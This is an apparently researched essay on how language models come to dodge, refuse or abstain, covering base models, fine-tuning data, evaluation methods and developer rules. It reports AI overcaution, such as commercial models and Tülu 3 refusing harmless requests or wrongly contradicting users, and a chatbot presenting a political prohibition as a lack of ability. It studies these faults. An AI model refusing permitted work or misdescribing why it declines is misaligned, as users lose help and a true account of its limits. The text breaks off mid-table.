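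Each question should ask only one thing, so that none has to be split. The set should include ordinary requests for information, requests for a verdict that may disappoint, and questions on sensitive topics. Some questions should be unanswerable, either because they rest on a false premise or because nobody knows the answer; otherwise the test would reward a model for never admitting ignorance. People and models need the same background information, or the test will partly measure who knows more.

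Because the surrounding document affects how a base model responds, researchers should test it in several formats, such as a forum thread, a reference page and an interview, and report the results for each separately. The format closest to a request for help gives the fairest comparison with an assistant.

Whoever labels the responses shouldn't know where they came from. Removing headings and phrases such as "As an AI" helps, although length and style will still give some of them away. The annotators should first decide whether the response contains the information requested. If it doesn't, they should record whether it is a dodge, a refusal or an abstention, with corrections of a false premise and requests for clarification counted separately. These counts mean different things for the two kinds of question:

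| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the information | Success, if correct | A guess or an invention |
| Dodge | Failure | Failure |
| Refusal | Failure, unless there is a good reason to refuse | Leaves the person unaware that nobody can answer |
| Abstention | Honest if the speaker lacks the answer, otherwise an excuse | Usually right |
| Corrects a false premise | A mistake, since the premise is true | Right, if the premise is false |

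At least two people should label a sample of answers from each group. If a language model labels the rest, the researchers can use that sample to estimate the labeling model's sensitivity and specificity separately for answers from people, the base model and the tuned model. Using a single correction for all three could make the groups appear to differ when they don't. For example, a labeling model that counts hedging as evasion will wrongly flag more answers from a cautious assistant than from a blunt forum user.

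A study needs about 430 responses from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in dodging from 5% to 10%, according to a standard calculation that assumes perfect labels. It would need more if the judge were imperfect.

Researchers should also decide what they are looking for before they see the responses. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, distinguish finding striking examples from establishing a pattern, such as "the model does this on more than 20% of prompts of this kind". They tested several methods that use language models to search for patterns in another model's behaviour, and between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. Their remedy includes testing each suspected pattern on new prompts. A few chatbot transcripts full of filler, like the ones Hoffman collected about Iran and poultry, are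 a reasonable source for a hypothesis, but testing it requires new questions.

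## Whether text prediction alone teaches a model to dodge

A base model trained on a lot of evasive text will not necessarily be evasive, because its output depends on the kind of text in its prompt.

Suppose 2% of the question-and-answer text comes from press conferences, where 60% of responses are dodges, and 5% of responses in the rest are dodges. Dodges then make up 6.1% of all responses (2% of 60% plus 98% of 5%). A well-fitted model would still dodge about 60% of the time when it continues a press conference, and about 5% of the time elsewhere. Under the loss formula from the copying argument, a model that gave dodges a probability of 6.1% everywhere would have an average loss of 1.70 on the press conferences, compared with 0.67 for a model that used 60%. Training therefore pushes the model to use any cue that distinguishes the two kinds of text, such as a reporter's name or the words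 "Mr President".

Prompts don't always make the setting clear. If the text so far leaves a 10% chance that it comes from a press conference, the model should dodge 10.5% of the time. Once the model writes a dodge, that dodge becomes part of the text it is continuing. Because dodges are much more common in press conferences, the chance that the text comes from one rises to 57%. The chance that the next response is also a dodge rises to 36%, assuming that dodges within a transcript are independent once the setting is known. So a base model can become more evasive over several turns, even if nearly all its training text is direct.

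### The assistant as a third kind of speaker

To make a base model act like a chatbot, people usually give it a short script with the labels "User" and "Assistant". The script differs from both a press conference and a forum thread, so the model has to predict how a different kind of speaker would respond.

Human text contains many characters who might fit the label "Assistant", including secretaries, librarians, customer service agents and the computers in science fiction. Text from after late 2022 also contains chatbots. Most of these characters try to help, but some apologise a lot and are not allowed to do certain things. If the script used the label "Henchman" instead, the likely response to a criminal request would probably be more compliant.

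*The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives some support to this view. It links the default assistant character of language models to a direction in their internal activity. This direction seems to encode traits of the character types the assistant draws on. Certain prompts and conversations can push a model away from that default character.

How often politicians, executives and forum users fail to answer therefore doesn't show how often a base model would dodge as an assistant. The model's rate could be higher or lower than any of theirs, and the only way to find out is to test some models.

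### Early chatbots that didn't know their own age

Between about 2015 and 2019, researchers built dialogue systems by training neural networks on pairs of messages and replies, often from film subtitles or social media. These text predictors became notorious for replying "I don't know" whatever the question.

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) gives examples from a system trained on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines. The system's top-ranked reply to "How old are you?" was "I don't know", with an average log probability of −0.79 (closer to zero means more likely). "I'm fine" scored −1.06, and "Twenty-five" was far down the list at −1.64. "I don't know" was also the top reply to "What are you doing?" and "what is your name?".

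The phrase appears in 0.45% of the sentences in the subtitles, or about one in 220. That is frequent for a single phrase, but too rare to suggest that film characters are generally evasive. The explanation is that a bland reply fits almost any question, while the probability of a specific reply is divided among many alternatives. Li's thesis, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), similarly observes that dull responses resemble one another, while diverse ones differ in many ways.

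Suppose 95% of people asked their age give it, with their answers spread evenly over 60 ages, and the other 5% say "I don't know". Each age then has a probability of about 1.6%. "I don't know" is about three times as likely as any single age, so a model that always picks the most likely reply would never give an age.

Li and colleagues proposed a different way to choose replies. Given a message *S*, the usual method picks the reply *T* with the highest log *p*(*T*|*S*), the log of its probability given the message. Theirs subtracts a penalty for replies that are likely whatever the message:

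log *p*(*T*|*S*) − λ log *p*(*T*)

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. When λ is 1, the score is the mutual information between the message and the reply, which measures how much more likely the message makes the reply. In the example about ages, suppose "I don't know" makes up 5% of replies to questions in general and "Twenty-five" makes up 0.01%. Being asked one's age makes "I don't know" no more likely than usual, so it scores zero. It makes "Twenty-five" about 160 times as likely, so that reply scores much higher.

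A second version uses Bayes' theorem to reward replies from which the original message is easy to predict:

(1 − λ) log *p*(*T*|*S*) + λ log *p*(*S*|*T*)

This is close to the idea behind the measures that judge an answer by how well it reveals the question.

Li and colleagues trained their networks in the ordinary way and applied the new objective only when choosing replies. On the subtitles, the first version raised the share of distinct word pairs in the output from 1.4% to 6.6%. On Twitter conversations, the second version raised it from 10.7% to 27%. The second version needs an additional network to predict messages from replies, but it still selects from the original network's candidates. The networks had therefore learned more specific replies than the usual method selected. Even picking the most likely word at each step gave more varied replies on Twitter than the standard search,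 with 14.8% distinct word pairs, so searching harder for the most probable reply seems to have made the replies duller.

The data was also part of the problem. The subtitle files didn't record who was speaking, so Li and colleagues treated each line as a reply to the one before, even though the two might come from the same character or from different scenes. Such pairs give a network a weak signal about how replies depend on messages, which probably pushed it further towards lines that fit anywhere. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018), a review of the problem, lists the objective as one possible cause and describes several later fixes that made the search cover more varied candidates.

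These systems are weak evidence about today's base models, which use context much better and usually sample words with some randomness. With sampling, "I don't know" in the example would come up 5% of the time, as it does among people.

### Base models that refuse

Language models can refuse harmful instructions before developers fine-tune them. In a 2024 experiment, three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful instructions, compared with 90% for the chat versions of the same models. Many researchers had assumed that models learn to refuse only through fine-tuning.

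An obvious objection is that the base models learned to refuse from chatbot refusals in their training data. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals read much like a chatbot's. Some recent models are also only loosely "base models". The developers of Qwen2, the next generation after Qwen 1.5, used earlier Qwen models to write some of its pretraining text and mixed in examples of instructions. They may well have done the same for Qwen 1.5.

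LLaMA 1's web text predates ChatGPT, yet the model still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long, moralising explanations. When the researchers pushed the model towards refusing, it often produced what they call an "incompetent refusal", a reply that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out. People often write such things online for innocent reasons, so this looks like ordinary imitation. These replies may also reflect the model's limited ability, since it sometimes just repeated the instruction.

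A follow-up test used Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public collection of text from 2020. Given a bare script with "User" and "Assistant", it refused 13% of the harmful requests. When the script began with a paragraph describing a chat with an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", it refused all of them, often incompetently. This is what we would expect if the model is predicting a character, and it means that a base model has no single refusal rate.

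Chatbot text therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it may well account for the polished style of the newer models' refusals. Models trained only on historical text would allow a stricter test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several such models, whose training text ends at dates between 1875 and 1930. One of the largest is Talkie, which according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English published before 1930. If its base version refused to help an imaginary poisoner, it would have to be copying people or fictional characters. Its chat version would be less useful for this test because its developers trained it further for conversation.

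Another objection is that developers filter their data. Google removed some unsafe text from Gemma 2's pretraining data, and if a filter deletes conversations in which someone helps a criminal, those in which someone declines will make up a larger share of what remains. This is plausible, but filtering can also make a model comply with more harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained one model on raw web text and another on only the safest part of it. After the same later training, the first complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the second with 43.8%. They suggest that a model with no exposure to unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

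The scoring in the 2024 experiment was also crude. It counted a response as a refusal only if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", so it missed refusals worded differently and, more importantly, every dodge. A base model could have answered many of the other requests with vague or irrelevant text. And because the experiment always chose the most likely next word, a model that gave refusal a 40% chance on every request might have refused all of them or none.

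Even with these weaknesses, the experiment shows that developers don't have to teach a model to refuse from scratch.

### Ordinary questions

Base models seem more likely to make up an answer to a factual question than to avoid answering. The best evidence comes from measuring how often they respond that they don't know.

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model only on Classical Chinese, the literary language that Chinese writers used until the early 20th century. Phrases such as "not known" appeared in 8.3% of its responses on familiar topics but only 3.5% on topics that its training text could not have covered, such as mobile phones. An honest speaker would use these phrases more often on the unfamiliar topics. The likely reason for the reversal is that officials in Classical Chinese texts conventionally say "this foolish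 minister does not know" before giving a confident, detailed answer. The model reproduced the formula in similar exchanges and otherwise produced fluent nonsense.

The model's average perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 31 for real historical events and 75 for invented ones. But this difference had no useful effect on what the model wrote. When asked what the internet was, it produced something like a Qing dynasty memo about manufacturing.

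Chen and colleagues also tested four sizes of GPT-2, which was trained on English web pages, and three Japanese models trained on Wikipedia and other web text. The GPT-2 models expressed uncertainty in about 4% of responses, with no significant difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. For example, one gave the population of Mars as 6.6 billion. The Japanese models almost never expressed uncertainty, which Chen and colleagues attribute to Wikipedia's confident style.

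Chen and colleagues conclude that the conventions of the training data entirely determine how often a model expresses uncertainty. The pattern across languages fits this, but "entirely" is too strong. The largest of these models has only 1.6 billion parameters, the Japanese tests used ten questions, and the count relied on keywords such as "perhaps", which often introduces an answer. The Chinese difference comes from seven snapshots of a single training run, so they call it suggestive.

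A much larger test gave broadly similar results. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with versions at successive stages of tuning. The tuned versions abstained more often than the base model on most kinds of question. This counts against the view that tuning removes a base model's admissions of ignorance, since the base model seems to have made few of them. The exception was questions that leave out essential information, such as what dose of a drug to give a dog when its weight is missing. The model abstained less on those after fine-tuning.

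The form of a question can also make a model abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) studied true-or-false problems with "Unknown" as a third option. Models often chose "Unknown" even when they had enough evidence to answer, and they chose the third option almost as often when it was a meaningless word such as "Cerulean". The base version of Olmo 3, an open model, had the same tendency, but less strongly than a fine-tuned version.

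All of these results concern abstentions, so a study that counted dodges in a base model's responses to everyday questions would be much more useful here. The existing evidence gives no sign that base models are reluctant to answer. Their usual mistake is to answer questions they shouldn't.

### Models in the witness chair

If models learn to dodge by copying people, they should also be evasive when the setting calls for it. But researchers who have asked models to play politicians, witnesses and psychiatric patients usually complain that the models are too cooperative.

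In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT impersonated guests on *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which a panel takes questions from the audience. Half of the guests were politicians. A representative sample of 948 British people rated ChatGPT's responses as more relevant to the question than the guests' real responses by 1.23 standard deviations, a very large difference. When they saw the two side by side, the gap was still 0.84 standard deviations. They also rated the imitations as slightly more authentic.

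The real guests had to speak live on television, so preparation may explain some of the gap. ChatGPT's responses also repeated far more of the question's words, and quite often all of them. Clayman describes this repetition as one technique for making a dodge look like an answer, so high relevance ratings don't prove that ChatGPT answered more questions. Still, if ChatGPT had faithfully imitated politicians who leave more than half of their interviewers' questions unanswered, its responses probably would not have seemed so much more relevant than the originals.

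Models can be evasive when prompted to be. *Reading Between The Lines* (Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes WitnessSim, a simulator that lets lawyers practise depositions, in which they question a witness under oath before a trial. Separate software tracks qualities such as the witness's composure and knowledge, updates them after each question, and instructs the language model how to behave. The evasive witness was more evasive about sensitive matters than trivial ones in 86% of cases, as a person might be. But it gave way easily, moving from evasion to a specific answer after a series of follow-up questions in 93% of cases, although a third of the substantive final answers were still hedged.

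We don't know how often the same questions would pin down a real evasive witness, so the 93% doesn't by itself show that the simulated one was too easy to pin down. Vetticaden and colleagues compared simulated and real testimony more generally. Two lawyers who read extracts without knowing which was which had no clear preference for the real ones. A third, who had worked on legal simulations and knew what machine-written text looks like, picked the real testimony in 45 of 50 cases and called the other five a tie. The simulated witnesses' emotional tone also varied less over a long session.

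Simulated patients have a similar problem. A real patient may take several sessions to mention suicidal thoughts, while a chatbot playing one may volunteer them in its first reply. Mohta, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios*, name oversharing as one of the two most common problems in the field, and *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) also treats it as a known obstacle to realism. Mohta and colleagues give each sensitive fact a trust threshold and a condition, and their software withholds the fact from the model until the psychiatrist has met both. The design is sensible, but it shows how little they trust the model to hold back information on its own.

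Telling the model to resist doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), the simulated patients were told to resist advice. Some trainee counsellors found this good practice, but one said the patient seemed stuck "in a loop" of polite refusal, unlike a real person. Human evasion varies with the question and the person asking it, and that variation is apparently the hard part to imitate.

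These patients are cooperative partly by design. *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that developers usually model patients as cooperative and truthful. Preference training may also contribute. Counsellors in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) wanted more resistance and ambivalence from their simulated patients, and the paper connects the problem to the agreeableness of models trained on human feedback. *Modeling Challenging Patient Interactions* (2025) suggests that such training keeps ChatGPT responsive when it should play a withdrawn patient, but this is a guess because the study did not compare different models.

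The models in these studies are mostly or entirely tuned assistants, so the results are poor evidence of what text prediction does by itself. A base model continuing a real transcript from the middle might be just as evasive as the politician in it. Researchers could test this fairly easily by cutting interviews off after a question, having a base model write the response, and giving annotators the real and generated responses in random order. The existing results do suggest that any evasive habits a model learns from interviews don't easily carry over to tuned models, which often don't show them even when playing the interviewee.

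### The missing experiment

A direct test of whether models copy non-answers from their training data would be to pretrain several models on the same text, changing only the share of questions that get a non-answer. Two projects have come fairly close, one with refusals and the other with descriptions of AI behaviour.

Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful web pages as conversations in which one speaker asks for something dangerous and the other politely declines and explains why. They varied the speakers' names and roles so that what the model learned would not depend on the word "Assistant". Adding these conversations to the pretraining data of a model with 1.7 billion parameters cut its compliance with harmful requests from 33.6% to 25.1%. They measured this after instruction tuning and further training on maths problems, so the effect persisted through both.

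Findings differ on whether the refusals spread to harmless requests. Maini and colleagues found no extra refusals in their main test of harmless requests that look harmful. But *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that their finished model, SafeLM, tends to refuse ordinary requests. It declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, on the grounds that the style was not appropriate, and it would not design an advertisement for nappies because they are a children's product. SafeLM's tuning data also contained refusals, so we can't be sure pretraining was responsible.

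Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, have the closest design. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 500 billion tokens of web text and added around 1% of synthetic documents about how AI systems behave. They then gave each model scenarios with a choice between a well-behaved action and a harmful but tempting one:

| Added documents | Harmful choices, scenarios the documents covered | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
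|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI systems behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| AI systems behaving well | 9% | 6% |

One percent of the data can have a big effect, and the benefit of the good examples lasted through tuning. After the same fine-tuning and preference training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model with good examples made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without them. The bad examples had much less effect. They didn't change behaviour in scenarios that the documents didn't cover, and after tuning, the model trained on them behaved better than the one with no added documents. If dodging works the same way, a small amount of evasive text might do little lasting damage. But the result may not carry over to dodging, because the models chose between two written options rather than answering questions, and they had read about an AI system's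 behaviour rather than thousands of dodges.

An experiment on dodging could replace the answers to 5%, 20% or 60% of the questions in a small part of the training data with non-answers. It would need to test non-answers in interviews and in assistant-style conversations separately. Replacing an answer also removes a fact from the data, so the same facts would have to appear elsewhere. Otherwise the model might fail to answer only because it had learned less. Each condition would need more than one training run, because two models trained the same way can differ by chance.

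This would be expensive but feasible. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours of computing time on H100s, a type of high-end AI chip, which would cost about $40,000 at $2 an hour. They got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in the last tenth of base training, so researchers could start with a nearly finished model and save most of the cost.

The researchers would test each base model in several formats, give all the models identical tuning, and test them again. The possible results would have quite different implications:

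| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Base models dodge more only in the format that contained the extra non-answers | Models learn each setting's habits separately, so evasive interviews should do little harm to an assistant |
| Base models also dodge more as assistants when the extra non-answers were all in interviews | Evasion spreads between settings, and political and corporate text matters more than its small share suggests |
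| Base models dodge no more than before in any format | At these amounts, copying is not a serious cause of dodging |
| The increase disappears after tuning | Base models copy evasion, but users of the finished assistant would rarely see it |
| The increase survives tuning | Developers who want direct answers would have to change the pretraining data or find a stronger kind of tuning |

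## Non-answers that developers teach through examples and rules

Nobody has run that experiment on pretraining data, but researchers have traced some non-answers to fine-tuning examples. They can do this because a few developers publish their fine-tuning data. One is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which made the open model Tülu 3 by tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 on about 940,000 prompts and responses.

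### The iPhone 13

Tülu 3 refuses many harmless questions about the iPhone 13. Murray and colleagues searched its tuning data for the phone's name and found several examples in which the assistant declines to give technical details about it. The examples were apparently meant to teach the model to protect confidential information, but it learned to refuse questions about the phone. The model is unlikely to be refusing because it lacks the information, since Apple released the iPhone 13 in 2021 and the training text of Tülu 3's base model, Llama 3.1, runs to December 2023.

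The hard part was finding the fault, because nobody would think to test a chatbot on one particular phone. Murray and colleagues wrote a program called SURF that searches for faults automatically. The researcher describes a fault, such as refusing a harmless request. A language model then writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features from a long list ("the query is in Russian", "the query is about cars"). The model under test responds, and another model scores each response from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the fault. SURF keeps the worst cases and gives each feature *a* a weight:

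*w*(*a*) = Σ *s*ⱼ · 1[*a* ∈ *A*ⱼ]

Here *s*ⱼ is the score of the *j*th case, *A*ⱼ is the set of features in its prompt, and the last term is 1 if the feature is in that set and 0 otherwise. The next round draws more often on features with high weights, so if a prompt about phones gets a refusal, more prompts about phones follow. The scores usually stop rising after 5 to 15 rounds.

Murray and colleagues did not retrain Tülu 3 without the iPhone examples, so the evidence for the explanation is that an odd behaviour matches an odd set of examples. The explanation is still convincing, because it's hard to think of another reason the model would refuse questions about this phone.

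### Other non-answers in the tuning data

Tülu 3 also sometimes responds to a simple question with a short story. Murray and colleagues found many examples of this in its tuning data, including a response to "How can I ignite passion for reading in my child?" that begins "Title: Alex's Literary Adventure". The finished model gave similar literary responses about 8% of the time on the simple questions they show. For a parent who wants advice, the story is a covert non-answer, although it isn't evasive.

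This is the clearest case so far of a model learning to dodge questions from its training examples. It comes from fine-tuning, where one bad batch can have a large effect, so it is weak evidence about whether models also learn this from interviews or forum threads in pretraining data. Murray and colleagues didn't remove the stories and retrain the model, so here too the evidence is only that the model's behaviour matches the data.

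They did test the cause of another fault. Ai2 had included about 11,000 examples that teach the model to challenge users' mistakes, partly to make it less sycophantic. About 250 of them reject questions about false inventions, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model learned to reject questions in this format even when they contained no mistake. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it responded that he did not invent it. Correcting a false premise is a good non-answer, but Franklin did invent the lightning rod, so the response was wrong and didn't give the date.

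Murray and colleagues trained several models with different numbers of these examples. The models rejected fewer real inventions when the researchers removed rejections of false ones or added questions about real ones with proper answers. All the models still rejected more than 90% of the false inventions. The developers could therefore have kept the behaviour they wanted, with fewer mistaken rejections, by also training the model on properly answered questions about real inventions.

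Boilerplate can be just as easy to trace. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appears in more than 100,000 of its tuning examples, including 93% of those with parts numbered 1 and 2. When Murray and colleagues tuned models on data without the phrase, the models never used it, so it did not come from pretraining.

Larger models seem to have the same problem. Ai2 fine-tuned the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Tülu 3 on the same examples, and all three learned accidental habits from them. The later stages of training strengthened some habits and weakened others, but generally didn't remove them.

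### Needless refusals in commercial models

The same search found needless refusals in commercial models from late 2025, all since superseded. The table shows what share of each search's 75 final prompts produced the fault.

| Model | Refused a harmless request | Wrongly contradicted the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% |
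| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% |

With the usual settings, the search behind these figures tries at least 27,000 prompts and keeps those that produce the worst responses. A figure of 100% means only that the search filled its list with needless refusals. The model could still answer nearly every ordinary request. Low figures are more informative. The search found almost no needless refusals in Opus 4.5 but filled its list with them for two other models from the same company, so developers can apparently make such refusals rare.

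Some of the refused requests were ordinary. GPT-5.1 refused a carefully balanced educational request about the Holocaust, and Grok refused a request for a timetable. Haiku 4.5 would not go into detail on how semiconductors are made, and treated the question as a test. To check that such responses weren't flukes, Murray and colleagues took the 45 worst prompts from each of several searches, rewrote each one 20 times and sampled 100 responses to every version. The faults usually recurred in tens of percent of the responses on average.

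Small changes in wording can still reverse a model's answer. Haiku 4.5 answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials and to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" every time, but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" On a similar sum, it replied that "5+8=13 is incorrect" and gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. A researcher who tried only one wording could conclude that the model always makes this mistake or that it never does.

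People who use the Claude app would probably have seen fewer of these faults. Murray and colleagues sent most of their prompts without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation in its app. When they included the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude, the faults became much less common but didn't disappear.

Tests for needless refusals can also miss dodges. Maini and colleagues used 300 harmless requests on controversial subjects to test the models they had pretrained on refusal dialogues. GPT-4o-mini sorted the responses into helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and only the last two counted against the model. A response that rambles around the subject without declining would probably be classed as unhelpful compliance, and so count as a success. The dialogues teach open refusal, so the test would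 detect a model that refused too broadly after training on them, but it would be less likely to detect one that had learned to be vague.

Although this test found no extra refusals, the introduction to their paper mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from refusing too much.

### How training on everyday remarks affects "I don't know"

A model can learn to abstain more often even when its tuning examples contain no factual questions. Wu and colleagues found this when they trained models on about 340 short reactions to events such as a late bus, in the voice of someone who feels incapable. They measured the effect by giving the "incapable" and "capable" versions of each model 817 multiple-choice questions from *TruthfulQA*, with "I don't know" as an extra option.

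The table covers only questions that both versions answered correctly without the extra option. It gives the average probability each version assigned to "I don't know".

| Model | "Incapable" version | "Capable" version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, three training runs | 10–13% | 3–4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20% | 4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 15% | 4% |

The two versions had similar knowledge, since their scores without the extra option differed by at most about two percentage points. The incapable version also hadn't simply copied the phrase, which appeared in only 4 of its 343 training reactions. The phrase appeared in 5 of the reactions written by someone who feels worthless, and training on those had a smaller effect.

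This is good evidence that tuning can change how a model answers by changing its general character. But while the models became more likely to say that they didn't know, they didn't become noticeably more or less likely to refuse. When Wu and colleagues tested harmful requests, the refusal rate stayed between 94% and 100% whichever belief they had trained into the model.

The roughly three- to sixfold difference between the two versions also overstates the effect of the "incapable" training alone if the "capable" training made its copies less willing to abstain than the original model. The models chose from written options, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would write "I don't know" in a conversation. Developers don't set out to train an assistant that feels incapable, but many refusals contain first-person remarks about what the assistant can't do, and it would be useful to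 know whether training on a few hundred of those has a similar effect.

### What developers now ask for

Developers' written rules increasingly distinguish open refusals from dodges. Anthropic's constitution condemns deliberate vagueness but lets Claude openly decline a question, on the grounds that declining needn't be vague. It also counts it as a failure when Claude adds needless caveats or refuses by citing unlikely harms. Anthropic says the constitution "directly shapes Claude's behavior" but admits that the model may not always live up to it.

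The equivalent document at OpenAI is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults, which a user can override only with an explicit instruction. One of its examples is a request for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. A good response starts on the plan, while a bad one lists ethical concerns that the user must address first. The bad response is on topic, polite and well organised, but it doesn't give the user a plan.

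OpenAI has also changed how it wants its models to respond when a request really is dangerous. The February version of its *Model Spec* (2025) refers to categories of instruction that require "refusal or extra caution". By October, OpenAI had changed this to "refusal or safe completion". In a safe completion, the model helps as much as it safely can. For example, someone who asks what happens if you mix two cleaning products could learn that the mixture gives off a poisonous gas and what to do after breathing it, but not how to produce more of it.

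For most people, a safe completion is better than a flat refusal, particularly if they only wanted to clean the bathroom. But safe completions make non-answers harder to count. A refusal is obvious, but a safe completion may leave out the detail the person asked for, and it is a dodge if the model doesn't mention the omission. A company that replaced its refusals with safe completions could report far fewer refusals while leaving many of the same questions unanswered. Whether this happens depends on how consistently the model says what it has left out.

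OpenAI revised the document at least twice more in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarifies how the model should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes concern legitimate reasons for not giving the answer requested. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records an October update that reorganised the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, and dropped most of the detailed advice on style. The October changes bring the document closer to Anthropic's approach of explaining the reasons for a behaviour in the hope that the model will apply them to new cases.

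Models don't always follow their developers' written rules. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with its Model Spec, and that a model may produce the right responses in training for the wrong reasons. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec, using 596 prompts that covered every section dealing with text. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response counted as compliant only if its median grade was at least 6. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

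The remaining 13% for GPT-5.4 covers failures on everything from conflicting instructions to tone, so it doesn't measure how often the model dodges. One prompt, for example, requires a single haiku even though the user has asked for three. The older models were also at a disadvantage because they were graded against rules written after their training. The test does show that OpenAI's models break the company's rules fairly often, even on simple everyday prompts, so a rule against evasive answers doesn't prove that a model gives none.

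### Political questions

Of the questions people ask chatbots, political ones are most like those in the interviews where politicians so often dodge. Anthropic's rule is that Claude should normally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, much as civil servants and teachers are expected to do at work.

There is a good case for responding this way. Voters need to know what a politician thinks about abortion because the politician may change the law. A chatbot isn't standing for election, and people can make up their own minds without its opinion. One model also talks to many millions of people, so even a slight bias could influence far more of them than a newspaper columnist's views. OpenAI has a related worry. It argues that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society would put it "in the position of adjudicating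 morality at a very broad level".

By Bull's criteria, a model that declines to say whether abortion is wrong has still not replied. But if it says openly that it won't take a side and then sets out the main arguments fairly, it doesn't mislead anyone into thinking they got an answer. Like Robert Rubin when he cited a policy of not commenting on markets, the model refuses overtly and gives a reason, but its response is usually more informative than his.

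This defence fails when the question is factual. Suppose someone asks whether employment fell in a city after it raised the minimum wage. "Supporters say that it helps workers, while critics warn of job losses" is balanced and probably true, but it describes opinions of the policy instead of what happened to employment. The model should report the figures and say how uncertain they are. Anthropic's constitution similarly calls for restraint mainly where informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence, and for a plain answer where the evidence is clear, even if some people won't like it.

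Many political questions involve both facts and values. To answer "Was the tax cut a success?", a model could say what happened to growth and the deficit, compare this with what the government had promised, and leave the user to decide whether growth or the deficit matters more. If it gives only the two parties' opinions, it has dodged the factual part of the question, which it could have answered.

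The boundary could be hard to teach, even though it is easy to state. Tuning examples that show a model staying neutral on abortion, gun control and immigration would all mention politics, so the model could learn to give both sides of anything that involves a politician, just as Tülu 3 learned to refuse anything that involved an iPhone 13. GPT-5.1's refusal to help with a lesson on the Holocaust looks like this sort of mistake, but its tuning data is private, so outsiders can't trace the cause.

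Anthropic and OpenAI both test their models for political bias, and both look at refusals as well as slant. Anthropic's test pairs prompts, such as requests to argue for each party's position, and checks whether the two responses are equally good. It makes sense to measure refusals separately, because a model that refused both requests would be perfectly even-handed. Two equally vague essays would also be even-handed, but counting refusals would not detect them.

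Chatbots made in China provide the clearest examples of factual questions that go unanswered for political reasons. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025, it told people who asked what had happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 that this was beyond its current scope and suggested talking about something else. Neutrality can't justify this, because users weren't asking for an opinion. The reply is also an excuse, because it presents a prohibition as a lack of ability. When asked about Taiwan, the chatbot often stated the Chinese government's position as fact. A count of non-answers would miss this kind of political control, because the chatbot answered directly.

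Such refusals do not always come from the model. Users sometimes saw the DeepSeek app begin an answer and then replace it with the standard message, which suggests that separate software was checking the text. Testing the downloadable model could therefore give different results from testing the app. The same caution applies to American chatbots, since OpenAI says its products include monitoring and policy enforcement in addition to the model.

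### Medical disclaimers

If chatbots copied their boilerplate mainly from human writing, we would expect it to change slowly, since each new model learns from much of the same text as the last. But medical disclaimers have changed quickly. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released over four years 500 medical questions, three times each, and counted statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

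| Year of release | Models tested | Responses with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
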